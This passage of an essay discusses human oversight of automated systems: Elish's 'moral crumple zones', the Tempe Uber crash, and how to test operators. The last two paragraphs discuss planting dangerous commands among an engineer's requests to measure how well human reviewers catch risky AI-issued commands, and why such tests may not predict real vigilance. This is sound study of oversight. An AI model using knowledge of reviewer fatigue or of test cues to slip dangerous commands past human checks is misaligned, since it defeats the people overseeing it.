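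Madeleine Clare Elish objects that when an automated system fails, the nearest person may take the blame despite having had little control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, because blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447.

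The Tempe crash partly fits Elish's description. Prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The NTSB, which doesn't assign legal blame, named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety culture as a contributing factor. But the operator had more control than Elish's term implies, since she could have avoided the crash by watching the road. Uber was responsible for relying on one person to stay alert through thousands of uneventful miles, when research had long shown that people do this badly.

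Process engineers would accept much of this criticism. Their own tables give a stressed person almost no credit, and they don't count an operator who has no time or no independent information. Green doesn't want to abolish human involvement. He proposes that before adopting an algorithm, agencies show evidence that their form of oversight works and submit it to public review. A plant that drills its operators and records the results does something close to the first of these.

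They differ more on whether a test can reproduce the real conditions. A company can plant dangerous commands among an engineer's ordinary requests, as Anthropic did with its testers. If she gets one every hour, she will look for them, and her score won't predict how she responds to a real one after eight months without any. Planting one every eight months would make the test realistic, but 29 engineers would all have to catch theirs before the company could claim the usual 0.1 probability of failure.

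The company could also keep planting commands at the faster rate permanently. The engineer would then face the same conditions at work as in the test and stay in practice. This would take some of her time and patience, and it would work only as long as she couldn't tell the planted commands from the real ones.
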